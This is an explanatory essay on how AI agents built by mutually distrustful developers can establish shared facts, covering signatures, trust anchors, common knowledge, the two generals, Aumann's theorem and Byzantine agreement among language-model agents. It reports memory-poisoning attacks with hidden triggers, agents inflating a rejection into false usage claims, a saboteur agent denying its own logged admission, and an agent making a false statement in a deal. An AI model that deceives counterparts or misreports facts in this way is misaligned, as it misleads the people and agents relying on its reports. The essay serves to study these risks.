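# Establishing Shared Facts Between AI Agents Whose Developers Do Not Trust Each Other

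## What two distrustful agents need in order to share a fact

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans a task, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, observes the result and repeats the cycle. Companies and governments increasingly use such agents to bargain over prices, exchange records and arrange deliveries with other organisations' agents. In this work the agents depend on facts that only one side can observe, and each side has reason to be cautious. The other agent's developer (the organisation that built it) could have trained it to mislead, and its operator (the organisation that runs it, often a different one) controls the machines and documents it works from. Long before language models existed, researchers in distributed computing, game theory and cryptography studied how agents in this position can come to share a fact firmly enough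 to act on it.

Suppose a battery manufacturer's selling agent, built by one company, sends the message "battery batch 81 passed its safety test" to a buying agent built by another. The buyer wants to put the cells into home storage units. Rejecting the statement if it is true would lose a good sale, and accepting it if it is false may lead to a fire in someone's garage. The buying agent cannot visit the laboratory. It has only a line of text, perhaps with a file attached, from a system whose makers it has no particular reason to believe.

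### Dealings between agents in 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025 such a sale was mostly hypothetical. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare and often confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses. But it already listed private information and the difficulty of forming credible commitments and trust among the factors that make dealings between agents go wrong.

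Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for an Australian government department. Their paper, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare by mid-2026. Companies kept their outward-facing agents on narrow jobs, such as answering customers from a handbook. Consumers were bolder, and their general-purpose agents had begun to appear as "users" of companies' services.

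Companies are building commercial infrastructure for agents anyway. Mastercard launched a service that lets agents complete transactions among themselves, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). A month later, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) described agents negotiating supplier contracts, though the other party may be a human. In October, Meta and the agent company Sierra (2026) announced the Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses. Shopify, Stripe and Walmart are among the partners, and a public draft followed within days. Private users' agents are already dealing with each other too. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, shows a man whose personal agent asked his sister's agent for her Netflix code. Both siblings used the same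 product, so distrust between developers was not an issue. The battery sale, which involves different developers and real money, is slightly ahead of common practice in late 2026.

### Five ways the claim can fail

1. Someone fabricated the test record. No test took place, or the batch failed and somebody changed the result.
2. The selling agent's own inputs deceive it. It reports faithfully what it has been able to see, and what it has seen is wrong.
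3. The selling agent lies, on its own account or because its developer or operator made it do so.
4. The message changed on its way, or came from someone other than the seller.
5. The claim is true and the buying agent accepts it, but cannot tell whether the selling agent knows of the acceptance.

The buyer reads the same sentence whether someone fabricated the record, someone deceived the selling agent, or the agent is lying. Questioning the agent more closely might expose a lie, but it will not expose a forgery that the agent believes, and a sincere agent may defend the false record very well.

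The possibility that someone has deceived the selling agent deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a deceived agent can still pass every ordinary check. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) points out that a legitimate, properly authorised agent that is working as intended can cause harm if someone has manipulated its inputs. The same survey cites attacks in which a few well-placed entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base make it behave as the attacker chooses on certain triggers, while its ordinary behaviour stays largely intact. A buyer who tests the selling agent with sample questions would probably notice nothing. The attacker may also be the agent's operator, who can control everything it sees.

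False claims can also arise without an attacker. In the AI Village, a long-running project that puts agents from several developers to work on common goals, the agents built a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and offered it to charities. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply in memory as a sign that the tool was useful, and repeated this in later messages. By the end they were telling prospects that Heifer's teams were using the tool on more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. This is an anecdote and doesn't show how often such errors occur, but the same thing could easily happen with claims about batteries, where "test scheduled" becomes "test done" and then "passed".

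The channel between two agents can be corrupt even when both agents are honest. An attacker can mislead the recipient just by resending an old message, which is called replay. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) includes replay among the attacks its system must withstand. For example, an attacker could resend a genuine notice that batch 81 passed after the batch has failed a retest.

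### Private, shared and common knowledge

The last failure on the list concerns what the agents know about each other. In the notation used here, F stands for the fact that batch 81 passed, K₁F means "the selling agent knows F", and K₂F means "the buying agent knows F". The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not".

Private knowledge, here the seller's: K₁F ∧ ¬K₂F

Knowledge shared by all: EF = K₁F ∧ K₂F

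Common knowledge: CF = EF ∧ EEF ∧ EEEF ∧ …

EF means that everyone knows F, EEF that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and common knowledge continues the series without end.

The higher levels of knowledge start to matter when the agents have something to lose. Suppose the seller will hold the batch back from other customers only if it knows that the buyer has accepted the test result (K₁K₂F), and the buyer will cancel its backup order only if it knows that the seller knows this (K₂K₁K₂F). The buyer's confirmation supplies the first of these, and the seller's reply supplies the second. Each further message adds one level, but if the channel can lose messages, no number of them produces common knowledge.

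In the standard definition, an agent knows F only if F holds in every situation compatible with what the agent has observed. If a forger could have produced the same file, the buying agent does not know that the batch passed, even if the file is genuine. Agents that may face fabricated inputs therefore know very little about the outside world in this sense. The weaker notion of common p-belief fits them better. It replaces certainty at every level with belief of at least probability p.

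Making a record public does not guarantee agreement either. Kozobarich describes a game in the AI Village in which some agents were secretly saboteurs. One agent admitted its role in the group chat, where all the others could read it. When challenged, it denied having said so, and it kept denying it after another agent produced the timestamped logs. Within a day, some agents had failed to find the message and begun to doubt the evidence, and the agent that first noticed the admission had apologised for spreading unverified information.

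### Accepting a fact, agreeing on a value, acting together

An agent accepts a fact when it treats the fact as true for the decision it is making. It can do this alone, and how much evidence it needs depends on the stakes. Suppose the buyer gains g if the batch is sound, loses L if it is unsafe, and neither gains nor loses if it refuses the batch. If the buying agent believes the batch is sound with probability q, the purchase is worth qg − (1 − q)L on average, which is positive when q is greater than L/(g + L). With a gain of $10,000 and a loss of $990,000, q must be above 99%. The same test certificate could be enough to justify buying ten cells for inspection but far too weak to justify buying the batch.

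Several agents agree on a value when they all record the same entry, for instance "batch 81: passed", but the entry need not be true. The agents of the AI Village once invented a document, spent a day looking for it, and thought humans were gaslighting them by saying it did not exist. Agreement also adds no evidence when every agent relies on the same source, such as a single forged certificate. Kozobarich recounts an experiment in which two agents rightly turned away an impostor, but both relied on the same identity signal, which the impostor might have compromised, and they treated their agreement as a second confirmation.

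Acting together is different again, because what each agent does depends on what it expects the other to do. Two agents can both be sure of F and still not trade, if the buyer will not pay before delivery and the seller will not deliver before payment. They can also trade without settling F, if the buyer pays a third party who releases the money once the buyer's own laboratory has tested the cells.

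Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a real case of agents acting together on thin evidence. The company gave 69 of its employees an agent each, and the agents bought and sold the employees' belongings without consulting them. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods. While arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent falsely said it had moved into a new home. The two agents still set a date, and the humans kept it. The false statement did no damage because the deal did not depend on it. The result is weak evidence about distrustful parties, because every agent was a version of Anthropic's Claude and anyone who cheated would have had to see the victim at work.

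### What a signature proves

Almost every scheme for making agents' claims checkable uses a cryptographic hash, a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used procedure, produces 64 characters for a file of any length. Changing a single digit of the file gives a completely different string, and a good procedure makes it infeasible to find a second file with the same hash. If the laboratory publishes the hash of its test record on the day of the test, the manufacturer cannot later replace the record without detection. The hash does not establish that the record was accurate in the first place.

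The other is the digital signature. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software computes a signature from the private key and the hash of a message. Anyone with the public key can check that this private key produced the signature for exactly this message, and it should be infeasible to forge a valid signature without the private key. The selling agent can sign "battery batch 81 passed its safety test", and the buying agent can confirm that the statement came from the holder of the seller's key and that nobody altered it. The signature doesn't show that the batch passed, because the seller could sign the same statement about a batch that failed.

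| What goes wrong | What a check of the seller's signature does for the buyer |
|---|---|
| Altered message | Exposes it |
| Message from an impostor | Exposes it, if the buyer has the seller's real public key |
| Old message sent again | Exposes it only if the signed text carries a date or a one-time number |
| Fabricated test record | Nothing |
| Deceived selling agent | Nothing |
| Lying selling agent | Does not expose the lie, but fixes who told it |
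| Buyer unsure what the seller knows | Authenticates the seller's acknowledgement, which adds one level of knowledge |

Establishing who told a lie is useful because a buyer can take a signed falsehood to a court or a marketplace, and a seller who expects this has a reason to be careful. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, requires every action to be attributable afterwards to an identity and a model. Its other three requirements are an identifier that a stranger can verify, trust across organisations with no common authority above them, and a way to check which model and prompt are running. A system could meet all four and still deliver a false test result from a known agent in its approved configuration. Many agent protocols also go no further than identity.

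### Trust anchors

Every check relies on a trust anchor, which is a person, organisation, device or assumption that the checker accepts without verifying. The buying agent, for example, verifies the signature with a public key that it takes from a registry. It may have grounds for trusting the registry, but those grounds eventually depend on something it has not verified.

A careful design names its anchors, the parts that have to be trusted. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), which describes a scheme for signing what agents produce, names four: the runtime (the software that runs the agent and signs its output), the signing key, the registry that admits organisations, and the program that verifies the result. Anything else may be malicious, including the agents and the tools that supply their data. If a corrupted laboratory database returns "passed",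 the runtime will sign "passed" even though no anchor has failed. A buyer who relies on that result is relying on the database, which the scheme does not protect.

Technical methods mostly move trust from one place to another. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) contrasts cryptographic proofs that a model ran correctly, which rely only on mathematics but require a great deal of computation, with trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that run faster but require trust in the hardware's manufacturer. The proofs cover only the computation. Even with a flawless proof that a program read the test record and found a pass, the agents must still trust the laboratory for the record's accuracy. Reputation systems have a similar difficulty. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that many ways of making them practical amount to setting up trusted authorities.

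Trust could instead rest on the agent itself. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing it on demonstrable competence, falsifiability and virtuous habits in handling knowledge. That may work for a person choosing an assistant, but a buyer facing a rival company's agent has seen little of its habits, and the developer could have trained it to display good ones. The AI Village agents took the opposite approach when they raised money for Doctors Without Borders. Their motto was "Verify the rails, not the custodians", meaning that donors should check the official payment links and need not trust the agents. The agents then put more work into verification than into finding donors, so checking can also take effort away from the task it is meant to support.

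The available trust anchors depend on where the agents meet. When several organisations have joined a platform with common rules, the platform can serve as the anchor, and Reid and colleagues call this trust "mediated". On the open internet, where there is no such body, they call trust "verified" or "absent". Batch 81 could be sold in either setting. Each of the nine cases that follow raises the questions of what the trust anchor is and what the buyer has left if it fails.

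## The two generals: why messages alone do not create common knowledge

Suppose that batch 81 passed, that the selling agent is honest and that the buying agent believes it. The sale can still fall through, because each agent wants to commit only if the other does, and neither can be sure that its last message arrived.

The computer scientist Jim Gray described this difficulty in 1978 with a story about two generals. Halpern and Moses later used it as the starting point for a general theory in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). In the story, two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will be defeated. The generals have not agreed on a plan, and they can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

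General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. But A does not know that it arrived, so A will not attack yet. B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgment, which also arrives. But B does not know that it arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it, so B waits too. A then has to acknowledge the acknowledgment, and this continues through the night even though every message arrives. The seller that would hold back batch 81 and the buyer that would cancel its backup order are in the same position.

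### The proof

A short induction on the number of delivered messages shows that no cleverer exchange would help. The proof assumes that each general follows a fixed rule that determines his actions from what he has seen so far, including his clock. It also assumes that neither general attacks if no message arrives, and that under these rules neither ever attacks alone.

By assumption, the generals do not attack if no messages are delivered. Suppose that k deliveries are never enough, but that the generals do attack in some case after k + 1. The general who sent the last message to arrive would have seen exactly the same things if that message, and any after it, had been lost, so he would have attacked in that case too. Since neither general attacks alone, the other would also have attacked, after only k deliveries. This contradicts the supposition, so no number of deliveries is enough.

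The proof depends on the demand for certainty, and much less on the demand for a simultaneous attack. Halpern and Moses show that no protocol can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. It is easy to design a protocol under which the other general will probably attack.

### Common knowledge and simultaneous action

Halpern and Moses explain the failure in terms of what the generals know. Suppose both attack. General A would attack in every situation he cannot tell apart from the actual one, and since neither general attacks alone, B would attack in all those situations too. So A knows that both are attacking, and by the same reasoning so does B. If F is the fact that both attack, then F implies EF, meaning that both generals know F. Repeating this step gives EEF, EEEF and every further level, so a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack.

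They then prove that messages cannot create common knowledge in a system where any message may fail to arrive. After a successful exchange, a fact is common knowledge only if it would have been common knowledge at the same moment had no message arrived. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) point out in *Common knowledge revisited* that for agents with finite memory, common knowledge amounts to some large finite number of levels. The agents cannot reach that number either, so the obstacle is not that the number of levels is infinite.

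The deeper reason is timing. When a fact is common knowledge, every agent in the group knows that it is, so all of them must gain that common knowledge at the same moment. This is a problem even if no messages are lost. Suppose a message takes either no time or one second to arrive, and the seller sends one without a timestamp. After one second, the seller knows that the buyer has it. The buyer cannot tell how long the message took, so it must wait one second after receipt to be sure that the seller knows this. The seller can be sure that the buyer has reached this point only two seconds after sending. Each further round of "the seller knows that the buyer knows" takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds, so the agents never reach it this way, even if the possible delay is only a nanosecond.

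Strictly speaking, then, no real network can create new common knowledge, and neither can two people talking across a table. People and computers still coordinate all the time because, as Halpern and Moses observe, most joint tasks need something weaker than perfectly simultaneous action.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives a case in which having many levels of knowledge is not nearly as good as having all of them. In the battery example, the two companies can keep trading the older cells or switch to batch 81. Only the seller learns whether the batch passed. The payoffs below are Rubinstein's, with L greater than M and both above zero.

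| | Both stay | Both switch | One switches alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 81 failed | M each | 0 each | −L for the one that switched, 0 for the other |
| Batch 81 passed | 0 each | M each | −L for the one that switched, 0 for the other |

If the batch passed, the seller's mail server automatically sends a message. The buyer's server confirms it, the seller's server confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 10% chance of being lost.

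Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a short proof that the agents never switch if the seller stays when the batch has failed. The proof starts with a buyer that has received no message. Suppose one batch in five fails and one message in ten is lost. Either the batch failed (probability 0.2), or it passed and the message was lost (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08). The buyer therefore believes the batch failed with probability 0.2/0.28, or about 71%. It would probably lose L by switching, so it stays.

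Next comes a seller that has sent its first message and heard nothing back. There are two explanations. Its message may have gone missing, which has probability 0.1, or the message arrived and the confirmation went missing, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Writing ε for the chance of loss, the probability that its own message never arrived is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε) = 1/(2 − 0.1) ≈ 0.53.

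In that case the buyer has received nothing and will stay. Switching is therefore worth at most 0.47M − 0.53L to the seller, which is negative because L is larger than M. So the seller stays too, even though it knows that the batch passed.

A buyer that has received one message, confirmed it and heard nothing more is in the same position. Either its confirmation was lost (probability 0.53), in which case the seller stays for the reason just given, or the seller's reply was lost (0.47). The buyer therefore stays too. The same reasoning applies at every later stage of the exchange. Even after forty deliveries, the agent waiting for the next message thinks it slightly more likely than not that its own last message was lost and that the other agent will therefore stay.

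A more reliable network does not help. As ε shrinks, 1/(2 − ε) falls towards one half but always stays above it, because the exchange has certainly broken down at one of two points and the earlier break is always more likely. The result does not depend on the odd details of the set-up either, since *Faulty Communication* extends it to more realistic message timing and to more than two players.

Most people would nevertheless switch after a few confirmations, and Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, defends them. He argues that the unravelling depends on a hidden assumption of common belief that the players are rational. Without it, a general may reason that anyone sensible would attack after three messages, and so attack too. Lederman cites several experiments in which many people did the equivalent. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) likewise found that participants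 in a simpler coordination game tried to coordinate when they had only a few levels of shared knowledge, as though it were common knowledge.

Lederman's point weakens the game as a prediction of behaviour, but it is of little help to a buying agent whose owner is cautious. To switch on these grounds, the agent needs good reason to expect that this particular seller will act after three messages. It could get that from a long record of dealings, but not from the messages themselves.

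### Common p-belief

In Rubinstein's game the agents have many levels of knowledge, but their confidence about the next level is poor. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, approached the matter from the other side, with common p-belief. An agent p-believes a fact if, given what it has observed, it assigns the fact a probability of at least p. Write BᵖF for "both agents p-believe F". Then F is common p-belief when

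BᵖF ∧ BᵖBᵖF ∧ BᵖBᵖBᵖF ∧ …

We can find a suitable event X instead of checking the infinite list. X must have occurred, and whenever X occurs, both agents must p-believe that it has occurred and p-believe F.

A much simpler protocol uses one message and no acknowledgments. If the batch passed, the seller sends the message and switches. The buyer switches if the message arrives. Whenever it arrives, the buyer is certain that it did, and the seller gives this a 90% probability. Both are certain that the batch passed, so the test result is common 0.9-belief. In the protocol with endless confirmations, the result is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more, because someone is always waiting for a confirmation and thinks it more likely than not that a message was lost.

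The seller gains M if both switch and loses L if it switches alone, so switching pays when

0.9M > 0.1L,

that is, when L is less than nine times M. With a gain of $10,000 and a possible loss of $50,000, switching is worth $4,000 on average. With a possible loss of $200,000 it is worth −$11,000, and the seller should stay. It could then send three copies of the message. If losses are independent, the chance that all three vanish is one in a thousand, and switching is worth about $9,800. Independence is an assumption about the network, and it fails if somebody is blocking the line.

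Morris and Shin (1996) state the general result in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*. If a game has finitely many players and actions, and each player would do strictly worse by deviating from an outcome when the payoffs are common knowledge, then for some p below 1 that outcome remains stable when the payoffs are only common p-belief. In the battery game the threshold is L/(M + L), the same level of confidence the buyer needed when it decided alone whether to accept the test result.

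They also show why confirmations do harm. An agent that expects a confirmation and does not get one becomes less sure that the other will switch, and if it is free to reconsider, it will. If the agents could bind themselves in advance to switch after the first message, later messages would do no harm. The problem also goes away if the agents share their losses. Suppose a lone switch costs both companies L, L is five times M, and the batch passes 99% of the time. By Morris and Shin's bound, the agents can then coordinate at least 94% of the time under any communication protocol. Separate interests and the freedom to back out make the problem hard, and agents from rival developers normally have both.

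Morris and Shin show that the result can fail when the agents choose from a continuous range, such as any quantity or delivery time for the batteries, instead of between two actions. In their example, even with p close to 1, the only stable convention is to take the same action whatever the facts are. The calculation above also assumed that the seller is honest and sends its message only if the batch passed. If the buyer thinks such a message has a 70% chance of being true, the test result cannot be common p-belief for any p above 0.7, however reliable the network is.

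### Ways around the impossibility

A **public announcement** can create common knowledge in one step. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children with mud on their foreheads. Alice and Bob are both muddy, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that at least one child is muddy. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she does not know that Bob knows this. Their father then says aloud, "At least one of you has mud on your head", and asks whether either can prove that their own head is muddy. Both say no. Alice infers from Bob's answer that he must see mud on her, and Bob infers the same about himself, so when the father asks again, both say yes. The children already knew what he told them, but hearing it together made it common knowledge, which telling each of them privately would not have done.

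A public announcement creates common knowledge if everyone hears and understands it, and if it is common knowledge that they do. For two software agents, the nearest equivalent is a log that both are known to read. Agents in the AI Village did not meet that condition when they could not find a saboteur's admission in their own group chat.

A shared clock and a deadline remove the uncertainty about timing. Suppose every message arrives within one minute, both agents read the same clock, and all this is common knowledge. The seller writes, "I am sending this at 12:00: batch 81 passed." At 12:01, as Fagin and colleagues explain, it becomes common knowledge that the seller sent the message. It does not become common knowledge that the batch passed, because that still depends on the seller's honesty and its sources. If a message can miss the deadline, the generals' problem returns.

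Halpern and Moses define **time-stamped common knowledge** for clocks that disagree slightly, as real clocks do. Each agent knows the fact when its own clock reads T, knows that the other agent knows it when the other's clock reads T, and so on without end. If delivery takes at most 60 seconds and the clocks differ by at most two seconds, a message sent at 12:00:00 gives the agents this kind of knowledge at 12:01:02. They can then act within two seconds of each other. This still requires guaranteed delivery and a known limit on how far the clocks differ. In looser versions, everyone comes to know the fact within some fixed interval, or eventually.

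*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) defines common knowledge in terms of events instead of clock times. When the seller sends the message, it knows that the buyer, on receiving it, will know that the seller knew the fact when sending it, and so on. By this definition, even a letter that takes seven or eight hours by pigeon creates common knowledge, provided that pigeons always arrive. The electronic mail game still doesn't produce common knowledge, because its messages may be lost.

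The harm from a short gap between the two actions depends on who is acting. Two obedient programs can usually tolerate it. Morris and Shin describe two self-interested generals who have no common clock and whose messages arrive either immediately or after a brief delay. Each second of attacking alone harms a general more than a second of joint attack benefits him. Each therefore prefers to start a little later than the other might, and in the only equilibrium neither attacks.

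An escrow avoids the problem because it alone completes the exchange. The buyer deposits the payment and the seller deposits the title to the cells. If both deposits are in place by the deadline, the escrow releases both, and otherwise it returns them. If a deposit goes missing or is never made, the agents lose some time but not the cells or the money. Neither agent needs to know what the other knows. Protected hardware can serve as the escrow when the goods are information.

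The escrow is now the trust anchor. Both agents assume that it is honest, stays in operation, and controls both halves of the exchange. The last assumption may be false, because an escrow can hold money and documents but cannot cancel the buyer's backup order unless the buyer has authorized it to. If the escrow fails or cheats, the agents may lose their deposits and be left with whatever claim they have against its owner. The escrow also does not establish that the cells are safe, unless release depends on a test by a trusted party.

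All these methods except the escrow also assume that the participants follow the protocol. Handling participants that lie, and tell different lies to different peers, requires other methods.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people who start from the same prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities before seeing any evidence, and then observe different things. It proves that if their opinions about an event are common knowledge, those opinions must be equal. This seems to imply that honest agents need only talk until they agree.

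To prove this, let W be the set of situations consistent with what is common knowledge. W divides into cells, each containing situations that agent 1 cannot tell apart. Since agent 1's probability for the event is common knowledge, it must be the same number, q₁, in every cell. The probability of the event given W is a weighted average over the cells, so it is also q₁. The same argument for agent 2 shows that this probability is also q₂, so q₁ = q₂. This last step works only because both agents calculate the probability from the same prior.

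In Aumann's example, two people have a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Two agents can know each other's opinions and still disagree. In one of Liang's examples, the agents hold probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3 and each knows the other's number, but they continue to differ because one does not know that the other knows its number. Repeated announcements do lead to agreement in a limited number of rounds. In another of Liang's examples, somebody has drawn the number 1 from the numbers 1 to 9, and Bob and Carly each announce the probability that it is 3 or 4. Bob knows only that the number is between 1 and 3, and Carly knows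 only that it is between 1 and 4. Bob announces 1/3 and Carly announces 1/2, and then both repeat their answers. If Bob had known instead that the number was between 4 and 6, he would have learned from Carly's first announcement that it was 4 and changed his answer. Because he repeated his answer, Carly can rule out 4, and she moves to 1/3.

The opinion they settle on may be less accurate than their combined evidence allows. Suppose a batch is genuine exactly when a binary digit on the cells matches one in a register, and each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The seller can see one digit and the buyer the other. Each reports a 50% chance that the batch is genuine, so they agree at once and neither learns anything. If they had shared the digits, they would have known whether the batch was genuine.

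Distrustful agents lack both of the theorem's conditions. They have no common prior, because different organisations built them from different data and, above all, because they start with different beliefs about each other. If the selling agent puts the chance of a forged certificate at 0.1% and the buying agent puts it at 10%, both can read the same file, report their opinions truthfully and still disagree without either reasoning incorrectly. The economist John Harsanyi defended common priors on philosophical grounds, arguing that rational people's beliefs differ only because their information differs. Aumann acknowledged that his own theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree.

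The agents also lack common knowledge of honestly formed opinions. Aumann notes that two people's opinions become common knowledge if they "tell each other their posteriors and trust each other". A posterior is an opinion formed after seeing the evidence. When a selling agent announces that it is 99% sure of batch 81, the announcement becomes common knowledge, but the figure may be a lie or rest on fabricated inputs. A model could include these possibilities, but the agents would then need a common prior about how often each occurs.

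Even a truthful probability estimate does not show how much evidence it is based on. In Aumann's coin example, someone who has seen one toss come up heads puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. A list of the tosses would show the difference, if the listener could check that the list was genuine.

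## Byzantine agreement among language-model agents

In the Byzantine generals problem, every messenger gets through but some of the generals are traitors, whereas in the two generals problem the generals trust each other and only the messenger is unreliable. By 1982, computer scientists had worked out how many traitors a group can tolerate and still reach agreement. Language-model agents often fail to agree even when the number of traitors is well below that limit, and sometimes when there are none.

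Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine the divisions of a Byzantine army camped around a city. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who can then compare what they heard. A traitor may say anything, and may tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat. The army needs a procedure that meets two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
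2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

The paper was written for computers with faulty parts, such as a sensor that sends different readings to different processors. Its mathematics does not depend on why a participant misbehaves, so it applies equally to an agent whose developer built it to deceive. A participant that misbehaves for any reason is called a Byzantine agent.

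### Three participants and one liar

Suppose a laboratory's agent reports the result for batch 81 to the agents of two buyers who plan to share the batch. The buyers' agents must record the same result. Messages are unsigned, but each agent knows who sent each message it receives. One of the three agents may be lying.

1. Let the laboratory be honest and tell both buyers "passed". Buyer 2 lies and tells Buyer 1, "The laboratory told me it failed." The second condition requires Buyer 1 to record "passed".
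2. Now let the laboratory be the liar. It tells Buyer 1 "passed" and Buyer 2 "failed", and Buyer 2 honestly passes on what it heard. Buyer 1 has received exactly the same messages as before, so it again records "passed".
3. Buyer 2 has heard "failed" from the laboratory and "passed" from Buyer 1. It would have heard the same if an honest laboratory had reported a failure and Buyer 1 had lied about it. So Buyer 2 must record "failed".
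4. When the laboratory lies, the two honest buyers therefore record opposite results, which breaks the first condition.

Further questions do not help, because the liar can keep its story consistent. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be suspicious of arguments this informal. Their earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), contains the rigorous proof.

The result for three participants also limits larger groups. Suppose some procedure let six agents reach agreement despite two liars. Three companies could then run two agents each, and if one company were dishonest, the two honest companies would still reach agreement. But three participants cannot tolerate one liar, so no such procedure exists. In general, a group that may contain m liars needs at least 3m + 1 members to reach agreement, which means four members for one liar, seven for two, and ten for three.

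Four participants, a laboratory and three buyers, can agree on a result even if one of them lies. The laboratory reports the result to each buyer, and each buyer tells the other two what it heard. Each buyer then holds three reports and records the majority. If one buyer lies, the honest buyers each hold two true reports and one false one, so they record the true result. If the laboratory lies, all three buyers are honest, so they hold the same three reports and record the same result. To guard against more liars, the agents must also relay what others claim to have heard, and the number of messages grows quickly. Under Lamport and colleagues' procedure, ten agents guarding against three liars exchange about 3,600 messages to agree on one value.

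### What signatures change

The laboratory's trick works because Buyer 1 cannot tell whether the laboratory or Buyer 2 is lying. If the laboratory must sign its reports, Buyer 2 can forward the signed "failed", and Buyer 1 then holds two contradictory statements that only the laboratory could have signed. Both buyers know who lied, and both can apply a rule they fixed beforehand, such as recording "failed". An honest laboratory cannot be framed this way, because it signs only one result and nobody can forge its signature on another.

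Lamport and colleagues show that signatures let honest participants agree on what one sender said, no matter how many of the others are liars. The 1980 paper gives a stricter requirement of 2m + 1 participants for m liars. The difference matters when every participant contributes a value and the group takes a vote, because the honest members must outnumber the liars.

Signatures relax the bound only if an agent can tell that a message is missing. If messages can take arbitrarily long, a dishonest agent that stays silent looks the same as an honest agent whose messages are delayed. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) uses the older requirement of 3m + 1, even with signatures, for networks where agents cannot rely on any limit on delays.

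Researchers judge such procedures by three properties. Agreement means that no two honest participants record different values. Validity means that the recorded value depends on what honest participants put in. For example, if the sender is honest, everyone records what it reported. Liveness means that the honest participants eventually record a value. The usual failure among language models is a loss of liveness, in which the group argues forever without violating agreement.

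### The number game

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, March 2026) tests agreement among language-model agents with a simple game. Each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round it sees the others' numbers and short justifications, proposes a number, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Consensus is valid if all honest agents finish with the same number and at least one of them started with it. The agents gain nothing from agreeing on one number rather than another, so they have nothing to bargain over.

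The researchers ran the game 600 times without adversaries. They used groups of four, eight and sixteen agents and two open Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters.

| Runs without adversaries | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of four | 46.6% |
| Groups of sixteen | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that adversaries may exist | 59.1% |
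| Qwen3-14B, not warned | 75.4% |

These are poor results for an easy task. Every agent sees the same list of numbers, so a one-line program that adopts the lowest number from the first round would produce valid consensus every time. Most of the failed runs ran out of time.

When warned about adversaries, the larger model was less likely to reach agreement and took about twice as long when it did, although no adversary was present. The warning may not account for the whole difference, because the prompt without it also told the agents that everyone was honest and that they should trust each other.

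Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four adversaries to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one adversary sharply reduced the rate of consensus. The honest agents mostly failed to agree before the deadline, and rarely agreed on a corrupted value. Failing to agree protects a buyer from a false record, but it also lets a competitor stop a sale.

The adversaries were also weaker than fully Byzantine agents because they had to send the same message to everybody. They could not send conflicting messages to different participants, which is how an adversary can prevent agreement in a group of three. The study tested one adversarial strategy and two small models from the same family. The number of runs is also unclear, since 25 runs for each of the twelve combinations without adversaries would total 300, not 600.

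Model size affects whether agents reach consensus. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) compared seven models in October. Agents running the open models agreed only when messages reached the whole group or a majority existed at the start. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, reached consensus even when they could talk only to their neighbours, because their messages included more about what those neighbours were doing. The 41.6% figure therefore describes small models and is a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026.

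*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) also found that agents tended to stall rather than be led astray. When up to a tenth of a population was made stubborn, the average opinion hardly moved, but consensus among agents running a Llama model fell from 100% of runs to none.

### Six malicious agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups of seven language-model agents gave correct answers on some tasks even when six were malicious, although the classical bound allows only two. This result was reported four months before the number game and seems to contradict it.

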